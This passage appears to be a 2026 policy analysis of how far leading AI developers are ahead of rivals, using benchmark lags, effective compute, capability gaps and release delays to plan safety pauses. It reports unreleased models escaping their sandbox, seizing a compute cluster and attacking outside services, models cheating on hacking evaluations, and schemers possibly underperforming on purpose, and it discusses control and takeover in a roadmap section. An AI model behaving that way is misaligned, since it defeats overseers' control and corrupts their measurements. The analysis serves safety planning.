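Other estimates fall in the same range. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guesses that K3 was six months behind overall and at least four. He adds that this is fewer months than before but "the months are denser now", since each one contains more progress. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives an estimate of four months. A fair reading of the evidence from 2026 is a lag of four to eight months on broad tests. Lags of one or two months come from narrower tests or tests the developer picked.

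### Reading the numbers before and during a pause

A leader that wants to slow down needs to know the catch-up time. The lag is a poor substitute before the pause and a worse one during it. Suppose the leader of the two developers who were six steps apart stops at step 12 on January 1, and the follower keeps gaining one step a month. On April 1 the follower is at step 9, where the leader was the previous October 1, so the lag is six months. On June 30 the lag is still six months, and a day later the follower draws level. The catch-up time shrinks by a day each day of the pause, but a leader that relied on published lags would get no warning.

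The leader also has to plan for the first rival to arrive. In July 2026 that meant using Moonshot's 5.3 months rather than the 7.7 months for Chinese developers as a group. As scaling01 acknowledges, the fastest of several companies may owe part of its steep trend to luck, so 5.3 months could be too short, but for a safety margin it's better to underestimate. A domestic rival can arrive much sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days after Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and its ECI of 159.4 was well within the margin of error of Mythos Preview's score.

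All of these forecasts extend trends from a period in which the leader kept advancing. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that anyone planning a slowdown should instead ask, "What would the US-China gap look like if we slowed down?" They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through routes such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. A pause by American developers would not affect the homegrown part but could slow the other. Catching up would then take longer than the trends suggest, which fits AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year.

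## Effective compute as a unit for a lead

A lead can also be measured by what goes into the models. Developers make AI more capable by using more computation in training and by getting more out of each operation. Effective compute combines the two:

E = C × A

C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run. A is efficiency relative to a reference date. If today's methods reach the same capability with a third of the operations that 2023 methods needed, A is 3. A training run of 10^26 FLOP today then has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, because a developer using 2023 methods would have needed that many operations to get an equally good model. Growth in A is usually called algorithmic progress, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of it comes from better training data.

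### How researchers estimate efficiency

To estimate A, researchers fix a level of performance and compare how much compute it took to reach that level at different dates. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes an early example. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. The result depends on the level chosen. Newer methods seem to add little at an easy level, because old methods can reach it with more compute, but they seem to account for all the progress at a level that old methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach.

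Some researchers measure efficiency growth in language models by picking a capability level, finding the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fitting a trend line through them. Others fit a formula that predicts performance from a model's inputs and its date, and treat the effect of the date as growth in efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the standard historical study, covered 230 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. From 2012 to 2023, that compounds to a factor of roughly 22,000.

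Newer estimates are mostly higher and very uncertain. Epoch AI collected estimates for pretraining with central values from 3-fold to 20-fold a year and error bars spanning 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The researcher who compiled them guesses 10-fold once all training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. The data are so thin that comparing a single pair of models can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. That rate would compound to a 240-million-fold gain over a year.

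The statistical method also typically assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given time, so it can't show that the leader is more efficient than the follower. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at MIT, has argued that this assumption biases the estimated growth rate, and that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than one prominent estimate.

### From forecasting to safety policies and back

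Effective compute became a unit of distance between AI systems in Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing some of people's work to doing all of it. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do a fifth of them. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than 5-fold a year in between, and could grow 100-fold, which would cover the distance in two years.

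AI companies then used the unit to decide when to test their models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) promised safety evaluations at every doubling of effective compute during training. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, praised this and pointed out that Anthropic tested only at every fourfold increase. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger. It also required new tests after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, which Anthropic counted in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them. The policy called the concept of effective compute "fairly new" and said Anthropic might replace it.

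Anthropic did so the following year. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires a risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when the company releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed. OpenAI has also replaced its beta framework. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal duties such as those under the EU's AI Act, uses the compute thresholds written into law, but the company's own Preparedness Framework does not depend on them. Anthropic knows its own training compute and can run experiments to estimate its efficiency, so its current reliance on a calendar and its own judgment suggests that effective compute is hard to use even with full information.

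### Turning a ratio into months

Suppose the leader has 4 times the follower's training compute and 1.5 times its efficiency. The leader then has 6 times the effective compute. Because effective compute grows by multiplication, converting the ratio into time takes logarithms. If effective compute grows G-fold a year,

lead in months = 12 × ln(ratio) / ln(G)

Estimates from around 2024 put growth at about 4-fold a year for compute and 3-fold for efficiency, or 12-fold for effective compute. At that rate, a sixfold lead equaled 12 × ln 6 / ln 12, or 8.7 months. Compute growth now looks slightly faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts it at 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. With efficiency growing 10-fold a year, effective compute grows 50-fold, and the same lead equals 5.5 months.

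| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Value of a sixfold lead | Value if progress runs twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 2-fold | 10-fold | 9.3 months | 4.7 months |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold | 8.7 months | 4.3 months |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 7.9 months | 4.0 months |
| 5-fold | 10-fold | 50-fold | 5.5 months | 2.7 months |
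| 5-fold | 50-fold | 250-fold | 3.9 months | 1.9 months |

The last column shows what happens if progress doubles in speed, for example because AI does part of the research. One year then produces as much progress as two years did before, so the annual growth factor is squared. In Anthropic's example, 9-fold growth becomes 81-fold. A lead of a fixed ratio lasts half as long.

Even an exact ratio would therefore narrow this lead only to between about four and nine months. As with score gaps, the lag depends on the leader's past growth and the catch-up time on the follower's future growth.

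The formula gives sensible results for the gap between the United States and China. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), many Chinese developers have around a tenth of the compute of the leading American ones. If this holds for training runs and efficiency is equal, the lag should be seven months at 50-fold annual growth or ten months at 15-fold. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows the gap "several times". If it leaves a threefold gap, the lag should be three to five months. The measured lags of four to eight months fall within the overall range of three to ten months, but that range is so wide that the match only weakly supports the formula.

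The same growth rates can be used to convert ECI points into effective compute. The leading ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If effective compute grows 15-fold to 50-fold in that year, each point corresponds to an increase of about 1.2 to 1.3 times. The 5.5-point gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Mythos Preview then corresponds to a threefold to fivefold difference in effective compute.

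### Efficiency depends on scale

The formula treats A as one number that applies to training runs of any size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by looking for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and swapped out its modern components one at a time. Most components improved efficiency less than twofold. The improvements they tested and the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network, together made training 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for the improvements they had not tested still brought the total gain to less than 100-fold.

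They then trained both types of network at several sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from the move from LSTMs to early Transformers. A better balance between model size and amount of data, which also matters more at large scale, gives a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of the 3,360-fold total gain that the researchers could reconstruct. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had credited the Transformer with only about 20 percent of all gains, though it noted that this could be too low if Transformers also made it easier to use more compute.

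If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of inventions came from two old ones, which yielded larger gains as developers used more compute. The evidence comes from small experiments. Epoch AI points out that they used at most 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, while the conclusions extend up to 10^23. The experiments also did not test better training data or reinforcement learning.

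*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post whose author disclaims expertise in training LLMs, discusses a small modern model called nanochat. Nanochat matches GPT-2, from 2019, but cost $73 to train instead of about $43,000. The author guesses that this 600-fold saving comes from cheaper hardware (6-fold), better use of the hardware (2.5-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold) and better data (8-fold). Only the last two reduce the number of operations needed. Together they reduce it 40-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year, which fits the finding that efficiency has grown slowly at small scale.

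The post also warns of double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity that it can use drops from 60 to 40 percent until its engineers restore it. Counting the recovery as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, and all the new chips as extra compute, would count the same improvement twice.

Because efficiency gains depend on scale, a leader's advantage in efficiency can't be separated from its advantage in compute. A follower that copied the leader's methods exactly would gain less from them in a smaller training run. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same refinement of the Transformer. The models' efficiency grows 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers, so a follower that already uses Transformers should expect none of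 that growth.

Efficiency may also depend on compute because researchers need compute to find improvements. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that compute for experiments is the bottleneck in research, which rules out AI researchers speeding up progress without more compute. In their model, if compute grows half as fast, efficiency also grows half as fast. Growth in effective compute would then fall from 15-fold a year to about 4-fold, and a sixfold lead would be worth 16 months instead of 8.

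A milder slowdown may come around 2027, when Epoch AI expects training runs to reach nine months, the length beyond which they stop making economic sense. Runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. If they stopped getting longer and developers did not compensate with more chips, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold. The 5.5 months in the table would then become six if efficiency kept growing as before, or seven if efficiency growth slowed in proportion to compute growth.

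### Catching up takes less compute than leading

Most of the fastest estimates of efficiency growth come from tracking how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by the research institute MIRI, distinguishes this catch-up efficiency from frontier efficiency, which is how much improved methods help the leader reach capabilities that nobody has yet. Frontier efficiency is harder to measure because it depends on what would have happened if someone had scaled up the old methods.

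The analysis used models from 2023 to 2025, with compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from Artificial Analysis. For each of several score levels, it fitted a line to the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines. As a check, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored the company's earlier Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute, a pace of roughly 40-fold a year.

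The individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. A reader objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result, because almost any later model would look efficient next to them. The reader withdrew the claim after a rerun without the two models lowered the average only to 44-fold and left the median at 16. The reader still thought the method overestimated the rate, because developers are more likely to have trained later models for the tests, and many of those models use more compute when they answer. The post's overall estimate for catch-up progress is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

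Whether the compute needed to match a given model falls 3-fold or 20-fold a year matters a great deal to a leader considering a pause. Suppose the leader has just trained a model with four times the compute available to its follower, and the follower's compute stays the same. The follower would need 15 months to match the model at 3-fold a year, less than six at 20-fold, and about four at 60-fold.

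The leader can't expect to advance at these rates itself. Distillation is one of the main reasons that catching up takes relatively little compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. But a distilled model needs a stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI explains that if the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can help a smaller run match its result, but it doesn't help another 10^25 FLOP run surpass that result. The 10-fold estimate in the table draws partly on catch-up data, so it probably overstates the leader's growth and makes the lead look too short in months.

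### Reasoning models break the sum

C was easy to define when nearly all training compute went into pretraining. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, where an operation can improve a model far more than one in pretraining. Epoch AI, writing with policy researchers from Google DeepMind, compares GPT-4o with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was probably built on it. The additional training likely took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, an amount that would have made almost no difference as extra pretraining. The score on a set of hard science questions rose from 48 to 77 percent, partly because o1 also uses more compute to answer each question.

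Adding up the operations would put o1's training compute at no more than 1.1 times GPT-4o's. An estimate cited by Epoch AI puts the benefit of early reasoning models at about 10 times the pretraining compute. The formula can match that estimate only if A jumps ninefold. That jump came from one invention, so it is little help in predicting how fast efficiency will grow next year. C also leaves out some compute, such as that used for training a teacher model or for the separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning.

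Another problem is that the formula leaves out compute used after training. A model that thinks for an hour can solve problems that it fails when it thinks for a minute. Its training compute and methods are the same in both cases, but its results match those of two models with different amounts of effective compute. A comparison between leader and follower therefore has to fix how much compute each model may use on a task.

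### Outsiders know neither number

Most leading developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It puts o1 at 4 × 10^25 FLOP but calls that figure a speculative guess. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute used by five leading developers, but such totals don't show how much compute went into any one model.

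Efficiency is even harder to estimate, because it depends on methods and data that companies keep secret. An outsider can infer a model's effective compute from its scores, then divide by an estimate of C to get A. But effective compute inferred from scores contains no more information than the scores do. Converting an eight-point ECI gap into a ratio of effective compute, and then into months using growth rates also derived from the ECI, gives the same result as dividing the score gap by the pace of progress. Effective compute is an independent measure of a lead only for someone who knows the inputs.

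### Why the unit is still useful

Defenders of compute measures can point out that compute doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. Even when the leader's model passes every available test, its successor can still be trained with ten times the compute. Predicting the effect of that increase requires a stable relationship between compute and capability. Whitfill and colleagues looked for one in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share the same algorithms. Within each family, the length of task a model could handle rose with compute along a fairly straight line on logarithmic scales, over about four orders of magnitude. The researchers do not treat the result as decisive, because it comes from only two families and the line flattened somewhat at the top.

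Compute can also be measured before there is a model to test. Epoch AI notes that developers roughly decide how much training compute to use before they begin, that auditors can check the amount afterwards, and that it is comparable across organizations. These advantages belong to C, the part of the formula that people can count, and make it a useful early warning. If a leader learns that its follower has started a training run with four times the compute of its last one, the leader can expect the new model to bring at least four to six months' worth of progress at the frontier's recent pace, months before anyone can run a benchmark.

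## Which capabilities a safety lead must cover

Effective compute and the ECI each describe a developer with a single number, but the size of a lead can differ across skills. Suppose the leader is ten months ahead in hacking, nine in biology, four in alignment research and one in automating AI research, for an average of six months. If the leader pauses for six months based on that average, the follower catches up in automating AI research after one month and can then use its better research to catch up faster in everything else.

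In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants independent testers to check powerful models for risk in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. His list is for deciding which models are too dangerous to release. A leader considering a pause would use that time to solve loss of control, and it can be ahead or behind in hacking, biology and automated research. Its ability to do alignment research also matters, because that determines how much it can get done in the time it has.

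### What a lead in each skill buys

A developer whose models do more of its AI research improves faster, so a lead in automating that research determines who pulls ahead. IFP, a Washington think tank, divides this work into software engineering, in which models write the code for experiments and training runs, and research taste, the judgment of which experiments are worth trying. Followers seem to be closer to the leader in software engineering. Kimi K3 was about five months behind overall, but scaling01 considers its coding comparable to the best American models'. It also matched Claude Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests how well models write kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently chips run a model. Faster kernels let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, which especially helps a developer with few chips. Evidence on research taste is much scarcer.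 Anthropic found that its models improved rapidly over eight months at open-ended problems from its own technical staff, but outsiders can't test rival models on those problems.

A lead in hacking can protect all the other leads, because a rival that copies the leader's model weights, the numbers that training produces, has the leader's capability at once. A leader with the best hacking model can search its own systems for weaknesses before a rival's model is able to find them, but this helps only if the leader fixes them. If the follower has the better hacking model, it has a better chance of stealing the weights.

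K3 is some way from being that kind of threat. UK AISI and CAISI had it attempt their simulated attack on a company network ten times, and it succeeded once. They concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody gives it initial access. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a single success is poor evidence that K3 could steal from a well-guarded AI company.

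In biology, a lead determines how much time remains before a follower's model can help people make biological weapons. This matters most when the follower publishes its weights, because users can then remove the safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, but CAISI scored only willingness to answer, not accuracy.

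If the danger begins at the level of human experts, the lead in biology may already be gone. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone has been able to download since January 2025, scored 38.6 percent on a virology test on which people averaged 22.6. That figure comes from a Center for a New American Security report, which appears in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also puts the best models ahead of PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Answering questions well is far from making a weapon, so a leader may still have time at higher levels of skill. CAISI and AISI have published a lag in months for hacking, but nobody seems to have published one for biology.

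Alignment research is different because it hardly matters how good the follower's AIs are at it, and if they are good, that helps. The important comparison is between how good the leader's AIs are at safety research and how good they are at making AI more capable. IFP cites an encouraging experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. They achieved a 97 percent improvement, while two human researchers achieved 23 percent in a similar five to seven days. But that problem came with a score, which much of alignment lacks because there is no quick way to check an argument that a much smarter system will remain honest.

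### How uneven the gaps are

CAISI's July 2026 results show how much a gap can vary by subject. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model at the time. The scores are percentages.

| Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing attacks on browser software (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 40.7 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 78.0 |
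| Fixing reported software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 81.0 |
| Olympiad science problems (FrontierScience) | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 95.5 |
| High-school competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 100.0 |

GLM-5.2 was 36 points behind Mythos Preview at attacking browser software and one point behind in mathematics. CAISI had found a similar pattern two months earlier with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32 percent on the hacking puzzles and GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent, but the two models were level on one of the mathematics tests.

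The tie in mathematics means little, because the high-school tests are saturated. On the much harder FrontierMath, K3 still trailed a seven-month-old American model.

GLM-5.2's four-month lag in hacking is also misleading, because it is measured against American models from February, before the large American gains of April. By late July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

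Hacking involves several skills. Security researchers judged GLM-5.2 equal to Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). If they are right, the American lead is much larger for attackers, who have to turn a flaw into a working attack, than for defenders, who need to find the flaw and fix it. Long operations also require planning. On short tasks, AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated network attack, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had never been among the best models at hacking. AISI can't tell whether models get stuck there because they lack hacking skill or because they can't sustain a long plan.

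More recent results look better for China. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that in October 2026 a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 57 percent of the tasks on Artificial Analysis' cyber index and came second overall. Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' general index. DeepSeek may have caught up with most American models in hacking. But CAISI and AISI test American models with some safeguards switched off, to find out what the models can do. If Artificial Analysis tested the public versions, which block some hacking tasks, its ranking is a better guide to what a criminal can obtain than to who is ahead.

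Among American companies' models, Mythos Preview led mainly in hacking, and only in some hacking skills. Amodei writes that it "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Mythos Preview. In CAISI's results, Mythos Preview was 16 points better at attacking browser software, nine points better at fixing software faults, and otherwise close to GPT-5.5 or behind it. On AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The previous OpenAI model had scored 52.4. Anthropic's advantage in browser attacks could not have given it time for a long pause, because OpenAI was already level in most other skills.

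### Measuring a lead between two crossings

One way to deal with this unevenness is to pick a level of skill that matters and measure the time between the leader's reaching it and the follower's reaching it:

threshold-crossing time = date the follower reaches the level − date the leader reached it

The backward-looking lag is how much earlier the leader reached the follower's current level. The catch-up time is how much longer the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The threshold view measures the lead at a level chosen for a reason, instead of at the level either one happens to have reached today.

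A leader planning safety work cares about two levels of capability, which may be in different skills. The leader's AIs reach the useful level when they can do much of the safety research. The follower's AIs reach the dangerous level when they could cause a catastrophe or take over the follower's research. If the leader reaches the useful level in March and the follower reaches the dangerous level in November, the leader has eight months of AI-assisted safety work, whatever the gap on the ECI. If the follower reaches the dangerous level in February, the leader has none, even if it is far ahead on average.

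The result depends on how reliably a model has to succeed. Mythos Preview, released on April 7, 2026, was apparently the first model to finish AISI's simulated network attack, and K3 followed on July 16. If one success in ten attempts is enough, the threshold-crossing time was 100 days. If a model must succeed in more than half its attempts, K3 had not reached the level, while the best American models now succeed in six or seven out of ten. One in ten seems the better standard for judging danger, because an attacker can try again. AISI estimates that a full run with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, and at that price ten attempts would cost less than $500.

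### Saving the pause for the moment AIs can take over

The AI 2040 alignment roadmap, a rough draft of a plan for a responsible company with a short lead, centers on a capability level called Min-H, for "minimum handoff". At Min-H, AIs are generally capable enough for a company to hand over nearly all the work of developing and aligning their successors, managing outside threats and making strategic decisions, provided that the AIs are also trustworthy. They must at least be able to automate both AI research and technical safety research, after some further work to bring out their skills. Min-H describes only ability, so a model can reach it and still be scheming against its developer.

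By default, the roadmap's company keeps advancing until Min-H, then stops increasing its models' general capabilities and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy and good at safety work. It then hands over to them, keeping some of the lead in reserve so that they don't have to rush when they build their successors.

The main argument for waiting is that a month of pause becomes more valuable as the AIs improve. Suppose AIs double the output of safety researchers today and would multiply it by ten at Min-H. A four-month pause would then produce eight months' worth of unassisted research today and 40 months' worth at Min-H. At Min-H, researchers would also study systems much closer to the ones they ultimately have to make safe. Advancing beyond Min-H before handing over should add less, because people still have to check the AIs' work and can't check it any faster.

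The plan also assumes that the danger before Min-H is fairly low. Until then, the company relies on control, meaning monitoring and restrictions that prevent even a hostile model from doing serious damage. Max-C, for "maximum controllable", is the roadmap's name for the highest capability level at which control still works without too great a burden. The company can be comfortable with the default plan only if Max-C is above Min-H.

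### The case for slowing earlier

The events of 2026 make that assumption doubtful. According to IFP, several unreleased OpenAI models worked together in July to break out of the closed environment OpenAI was running them in, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. Anthropic and AISI later reported similar but smaller incidents. These models were presumably below Min-H, and control had already failed. The roadmap accepts that a company might have to pause earlier if control stops working, but guesses that taking some risk as capabilities rise is still worth it because the time saved is so useful later.

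The roadmap allows for an earlier slowdown in two other cases. A company with a large lead can pause before Min-H and still have time for a second pause there. A leading country with poor security can slow down early if its companies act together and the foreign follower advances mainly by using leaked models and methods. The follower then slows down too, so the leading country loses almost none of its lead. It could slow to the pace the follower would manage on its own, and might never need to stop completely.

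Saving the whole lead for one moment may also fail in practice, because the company would have to recognize that moment and then stop just when its models had become most valuable. The roadmap predicts that companies will go past the important levels without a deliberate decision. It calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" of its own plan, because the company has so little time to spend. A leader could also lose its lead before reaching Min-H.

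The argument for waiting is convincing about how much a month is worth, but it assumes that the leader will still have that month and that control will last until then. A leader that can't rely on either has good reason to use part of its lead earlier, especially since Amodei thinks researchers can already learn a lot from current models. IFP describes a more gradual approach, in which companies move computing power and staff out of the riskiest work once a threshold in automated research is crossed. They could put these resources into safety research, protecting society or useful applications, and AI could still advance much faster than it does today. With several such thresholds, a leader's whole lead would not depend on recognizing a single one.

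### Whether anyone can measure the thresholds

Both approaches require someone to notice when a model has crossed a threshold. IFP considers the automation of AI research and its risks understudied, and the data conflict even on whether progress has sped up. Anthropic's Mythos models started a new, higher trend on the company's own benchmarks, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarks had shown no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

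Hacking tests are among the most developed, but they have problems too. UK AISI found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. It also found that the limit on computing power affects how fast the frontier appears to move. On the simulated network attack, that limit is 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower when CAISI left out the developer's recommended instructions. So when a model crosses a threshold depends partly on the tester's choices.

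Min-H is much harder to measure. It depends on what AIs could do if they were aligned and their developer brought out their skills fully, which no test can establish directly. It may also depend on conceptual research that people struggle to grade. If AIs turn out to be relatively bad at such research, they could automate most of AI development long before they reach Min-H. A company that judged by coding skill would then pause too early, with AIs that couldn't do the safety work it had paused for. If it waited for Min-H instead, it would have to keep control of its models through a period of very rapid progress. A scheming model could make measurement even harder by doing badly on purpose.

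The measurement objection is therefore strong against Min-H but weaker against hacking thresholds. Testers can give the leader's and the follower's models the same simulated attack with the same limits, so some of the errors will affect both alike. Using an average score doesn't avoid the problem, since someone still has to decide which score is dangerous. To allow for the errors, a leader should count the follower as having reached a dangerous level after a single success, but count its own AIs as having reached a useful level only once they succeed reliably on work that experts have checked.

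## Unreleased models and misleading release dates

The 100-day gap between Claude Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 on AISI's simulated network attack is measured between their announcements. Anthropic's staff had already been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when it was announced, and Moonshot's staff had presumably had K3 for a while too. Most published lags have this weakness, because outsiders can date a release but seldom know when a developer first had the model. The earlier date matters more for safety, because staff can use a model to build its successor, or lose control of it, from the first day it runs inside the company.

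### Correcting for the release delay

Suppose the leader releases a model and the follower releases an equally capable one some months later. The time between the two releases is the release lag. Both developers had their models before releasing them, so moving each date back by that developer's release delay gives the internal lag:

internal lag = release lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

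Suppose the leader's staff start using a model on January 1 and the leader releases it 3.5 months later, in mid-April. The follower releases a matching model in mid-September, five months after the leader, having used it internally for one month. The follower therefore had the capability in mid-August, and the internal lag is 5 + 3.5 − 1 = 7.5 months. The five-month gap between release dates understates the lead by a third.

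With the delays reversed, release dates make the lead look longer than it is. The leader now releases its model on February 1, after one month of internal use, and the follower releases a matching model on July 1, after 3.5 months of internal use. The release lag is still five months, but the follower had its model in mid-March, so the internal lag is only 2.5 months. If the release lag had been two months, the follower would have had the capability two weeks before the leader did.

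Equal release delays cancel out, however long they are, and only the delays of the two models being compared matter. K3 was about level with GPT-5.3 Codex, so correcting K3's five-month lag requires the release delays of those two models, not Mythos Preview's. scaling01 didn't attempt the correction because most models' internal dates are unknown, and for consistency dated even Mythos Preview from its announcement.

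### Mythos Preview, date by date

Anthropic has published enough dates to trace one case. It made the first early version of Mythos Preview available for internal use on February 24, according to the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). It announced the model on April 7 and gave access only to partners that maintain important software. A second *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), dated June 9, covers Claude Fable 5, which went on general release, and Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners.

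| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff get an early version of Mythos Preview | 0 |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives partners access | 42 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 105 |
| June 12 | The US government restricts Fable 5, and Anthropic disables it for everyone | 108 |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 | 127 |

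Mythos Preview's release delay was 42 days if limited access counts as a release. Anthropic never made the model generally available, so the delay has no end date if only general release counts. The public waited 105 days for a different model, Fable 5, with nearly the same ECI (160, compared with an estimated 161 for Mythos Preview). Fable 5 did not end the wait for hacking and biology, because its safeguards detect requests on those subjects and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8.

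The forecast lag also depends on the starting date. On scaling01's trend line, the best Chinese model reaches Mythos Preview's score on March 7, 2027. That is 9 months after Fable 5's release, 11 months after Mythos Preview's announcement and 12 months after Anthropic's staff first had it. If the Chinese developer uses its model internally for a month before releasing it, the internal lag will be a little over 11 months.

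The correction can even change which American company was ahead. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the two models' ECI scores were within the margin of error. Adding Anthropic's 42 days of internal use before the announcement gives 58 days. If OpenAI's staff used GPT-5.5 Pro for more than 58 days before its release, OpenAI reached that level first.

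OpenAI had a longer delay with GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and was released about seven months later, in March 2023, after a long period of safety testing and adjustment. Epoch AI's longest Chinese lag, 14 months, runs from that release to May 2024. The lag would be 21 months if measured from the end of GPT-4's training, minus the time the Chinese developer kept its own model in-house. OpenAI could wait that long because no rival released a comparable model in the meantime, but Anthropic did not have as much time in 2026.

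### What makes the delay longer or shorter

Safety testing can delay both internal use and release. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from wide internal use for 24 hours, the first time it had done so, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. It then decided against a general release, largely because of the model's hacking skill. OpenAI spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6's safeguards before launching it. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra broadly but limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. A partial release like this prolongs the delay only for the dangerous skills. scaling01 thinks that more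 thorough testing by American developers could add about a month to the real gap with China.

Cost can also delay a release. According to a commenter in the forum thread *System Card*, Anthropic charged Mythos Preview's partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus. A model that expensive probably needs a lot of chips to serve, which gives its developer a reason to wait for a smaller version. scaling01 suspects that Fable 5 is such a version, distilled from Mythos Preview. Customers still complained about Fable 5's price, and in September Anthropic released updated models partly in response.

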